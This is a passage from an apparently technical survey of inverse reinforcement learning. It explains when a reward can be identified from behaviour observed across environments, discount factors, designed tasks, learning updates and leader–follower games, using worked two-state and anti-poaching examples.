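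Watching a soft policy learner's updates doesn't make any of these assumptions more informative, because each one narrows the same class of rewards to the same set with or without the updates. For a gradient learner with no entropy bonus, the final policy gives only inequalities on the reward, and assuming that the reward depends only on the state can't turn them into exact values. That assumption can, however, supply what is missing from the equations given by an exact gradient step.

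### Changing the environment

Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever neither source is at least as informative as the other. They also observe that most sources share much the same ambiguity within a single environment. Observing behavior under the same reward in different environments is more promising.

Each environment has its own shaping terms. Cao and colleagues show that the soft-optimal policies from two environments identify the reward up to a constant if the only shaping terms the environments share are constants. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent condition that is easier to check. They place the entries of I − γP for the two environments side by side in a matrix with one row for each state and action. The matrix has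 2S columns, where S is the number of states, and its rank must be 2S − 1.

The original and exchanged versions of the two-state task pass this test. The original task gives two equations:

r(X,switch) − 2r(X,stay) + r(Y,stay) = 1

r(Y,switch) − 2r(Y,stay) + r(X,stay) = −2

The exchanged task gives the same two with the actions in X swapped:

r(X,stay) − 2r(X,switch) + r(Y,stay) = 1

r(Y,switch) − 2r(Y,stay) + r(X,switch) = −2

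The two equations that equal 1 together imply that both rewards in X are the same. The reward for staying in Y must then be 1 higher, and the reward for leaving Y must equal the rewards in X. Only a constant added to all four rewards remains unknown, and one equation is left over as a check.

#### Two discount factors

Sometimes the environment can stay as it is and only the discount factor needs to differ. In the two-state task,

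I_X = [r(X,switch) − r(X,stay)] + [γ/(1 − γ)] × [r(Y,stay) − r(X,stay)].

An observer who sees soft-optimal policies for γ = 0.5 and γ = 0.9 finds that I_X is 1 and 9, respectively. The multiplier γ/(1 − γ) has the same values. So the reward for staying in Y must be 1 higher than for staying in X, and the two actions in X must have the same immediate reward.

If the discount factors were 0.5 and 0.51, the rank condition would still hold, but the multipliers would differ by only 0.04, so any error in the measured change in I_X would be multiplied by about 25 in the answer.

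Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors are enough under exactly the condition that makes a state-only reward identifiable. Both methods rely on the learner's actions leading to different places. On the chessboard, the learner spends every second step on a black square whatever it does, so no number of discount factors reveals how much it likes black squares.

The colour of the square is a simple example of what Rolland and colleagues call an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of the agent's actions. Weather and stock-market movements are more familiar examples. An agent that enjoys sunny days but can't affect the weather never makes a decision that reveals this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that when the state includes such a variable, no number of experts is enough to identify a general reward, even if the variable behaves differently in each expert's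 environment.

#### Settling for prediction

The observer may not need to identify the reward itself. Rolland and colleagues also give a rank condition under which any reward that fits the observed experts produces optimal behaviour in another environment. The condition holds when observing an expert in that environment would not rule out any more of these rewards.

An experiment tested this in a windy grid with 400 combinations of position and wind direction. The reward was never identifiable. After four experts with different wind patterns, adding more did not narrow the class of possible rewards any further. A policy trained on the recovered reward was still optimal under a new wind pattern.

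In a model of a firm's investment decisions, also with 400 states, the matrix had a rank of 552 instead of the required 799, because the firm can't influence shocks to its productivity. Even so, two environments were enough to predict the firm's behaviour in a third with much larger shocks. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, they could recover it exactly. This assumption also determined the additive constant, because no combination of those features is constant.

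The rank condition held in all 100 trials on random tasks with 18 states and 5 actions. But an observer who can only estimate the transition probabilities needs a safety margin, because a tiny error can raise a matrix's rank. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and transition matrices accurate to within 0.01, the estimated matrix's second-smallest singular value has to exceed about 0.025 to guarantee that the true matrix meets the condition.

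#### A learner in two environments

Rolland and colleagues suggest that an observer could follow one agent whose environment changes instead of finding two experts. Their theory requires the agent to adapt fully before the observer uses its policy. If the agent is a soft policy learner, the observer doesn't need to wait, because one exact update before the change and one after it determine the same two classes as two converged policies would, and hence the same reward. Further updates in either environment give no more information about the reward.

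The observer still has to know that the learner is adapting. Suppose the actions in X are exchanged after the learner has converged in the original two-state task. If the observer mistook the learner's next policy for a converged one, it would calculate gains of about (1.07, −2.07) instead of (1, −2). No single reward fits both environments with those gains, so the observer could use the left-over equation to detect the mistake.

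Observing the learner's updates helps far more if it follows the gradient without an entropy bonus. Its two converged policies still leave the reward's scale unknown. But two exact gradient steps of known size, one in each environment, identify the reward up to a constant, provided that the learner visits every state and the rank condition holds.

### Letting the observer choose the tasks

An observer who can design the tasks gets exact values even from hard-optimal behaviour. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person whose reward in each state is the sum of a fixed, unknown reward θ(s) and a known reward R(s) that comes with the task. For example, θ would cover good driving habits and R would cover successful parking.

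In one construction, the person can either remain in a state or leave for a reference state whose total reward is zero. The person remains if the unknown reward θ(s) plus the observer's added reward R(s) is positive, and leaves if the sum is negative. By adjusting R(s) after each demonstration, the observer can halve the range of possible values of θ(s) for every state at once. If θ lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate every value to within 0.01, however many states there are.

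This also recovers the scale, because R is in known units. Changing only the transitions couldn't do that for a hard-optimal agent, which behaves identically when its whole reward doubles. Changing only the added reward can recover the scale but can't rule out shaping. In the original two-state task, an observer could raise the penalty for moving to Y until the agent stopped moving there, and so measure I_X as 1. But the agent would stop at the same penalty under every shaped version of the reward.

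Amin and colleagues' condition for identifying a reward in a fixed environment is that the available policies differ in how often they visit states, in every direction along which the reward could vary. A shaping term fails this condition because it adds the same amount to every policy's return, so comparing policies can't reveal it. For state-only rewards, Amin and colleagues prove that a constant is the only difference that never affects optimal behaviour in any task of the kind they study. An observer who has removed every other ambiguity from such a reward therefore knows all that matters for optimal behaviour in those tasks.

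If someone else chooses the tasks, the observer may never identify the reward, since the same task could keep recurring. The observer can still limit its mistakes. For a reward described by d unknown numbers, Amin and colleagues' algorithm acts more than ε worse than the person would have at most on the order of d² ln(d/ε) times.

Here a learner could replace most of the demonstrations. In the stay-or-leave construction, the advantage of remaining is a known multiple of θ(s) + R(s). A single exact gradient step of known size therefore reveals θ(s) directly, where an optimal choice reveals only on which side of −R(s) it lies. If the step size is unknown but constant, a second task with a different R fixes it. (This, too, is a calculation.)

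### When the observer is part of the environment

In a game, the observer can change the other player's situation by acting differently. Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it. The follower chooses soft-optimally with a known temperature, so the log-odds of its choices depend on its rewards averaged over the leader's actions.

Suppose rangers patrol the north of a park a quarter of the time and the south otherwise, and a poacher decides where to go without knowing where they are that day. One poacher prefers the south by 3 when the rangers are in the north, and prefers the north by 1 when they are in the south. These preferences average to zero, so the poacher picks a side by coin toss. A second poacher who doesn't care about the rangers at all would do the same. If the rangers split their time equally, the first poacher's average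 preference becomes 1 in favour of the south, and at a temperature of 1 it goes north only 27 per cent of the time. The second poacher still tosses a coin. (The example is invented for illustration.)

Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games, no amount of data from one fixed leader policy is enough to choose a good policy. Their algorithm therefore keeps changing the leader's policy, each time choosing the one expected to reveal most about the follower's reward. After K observations, the leader's expected shortfall from the best policy is roughly proportional to 1/√K, and in the hardest games no method can improve on that rate. The guarantee requires a preliminary phase whose length can grow exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards relative to its temperature. In simulations of an anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed methods that observed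 a fixed equilibrium.

The follower in this work responds optimally at once, within the limits of its randomness. If it learned gradually from its expected rewards, its updates under a fixed patrol would depend on the same averages, so watching them would not distinguish the two poachers. A poacher that adjusted after each trip would reveal more to an observer who knew its update rule and where the rangers had been that day, because each adjustment would reflect a single encounter.

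When several agents learn together, as in the work of Caliskan and colleagues, they change one another's environments without anyone planning it. Each update then reflects a different average over the other agents' actions, so later updates could rule out rewards that the first one allowed, even for soft policy learners. The published theorem treats each update separately and doesn't use this.
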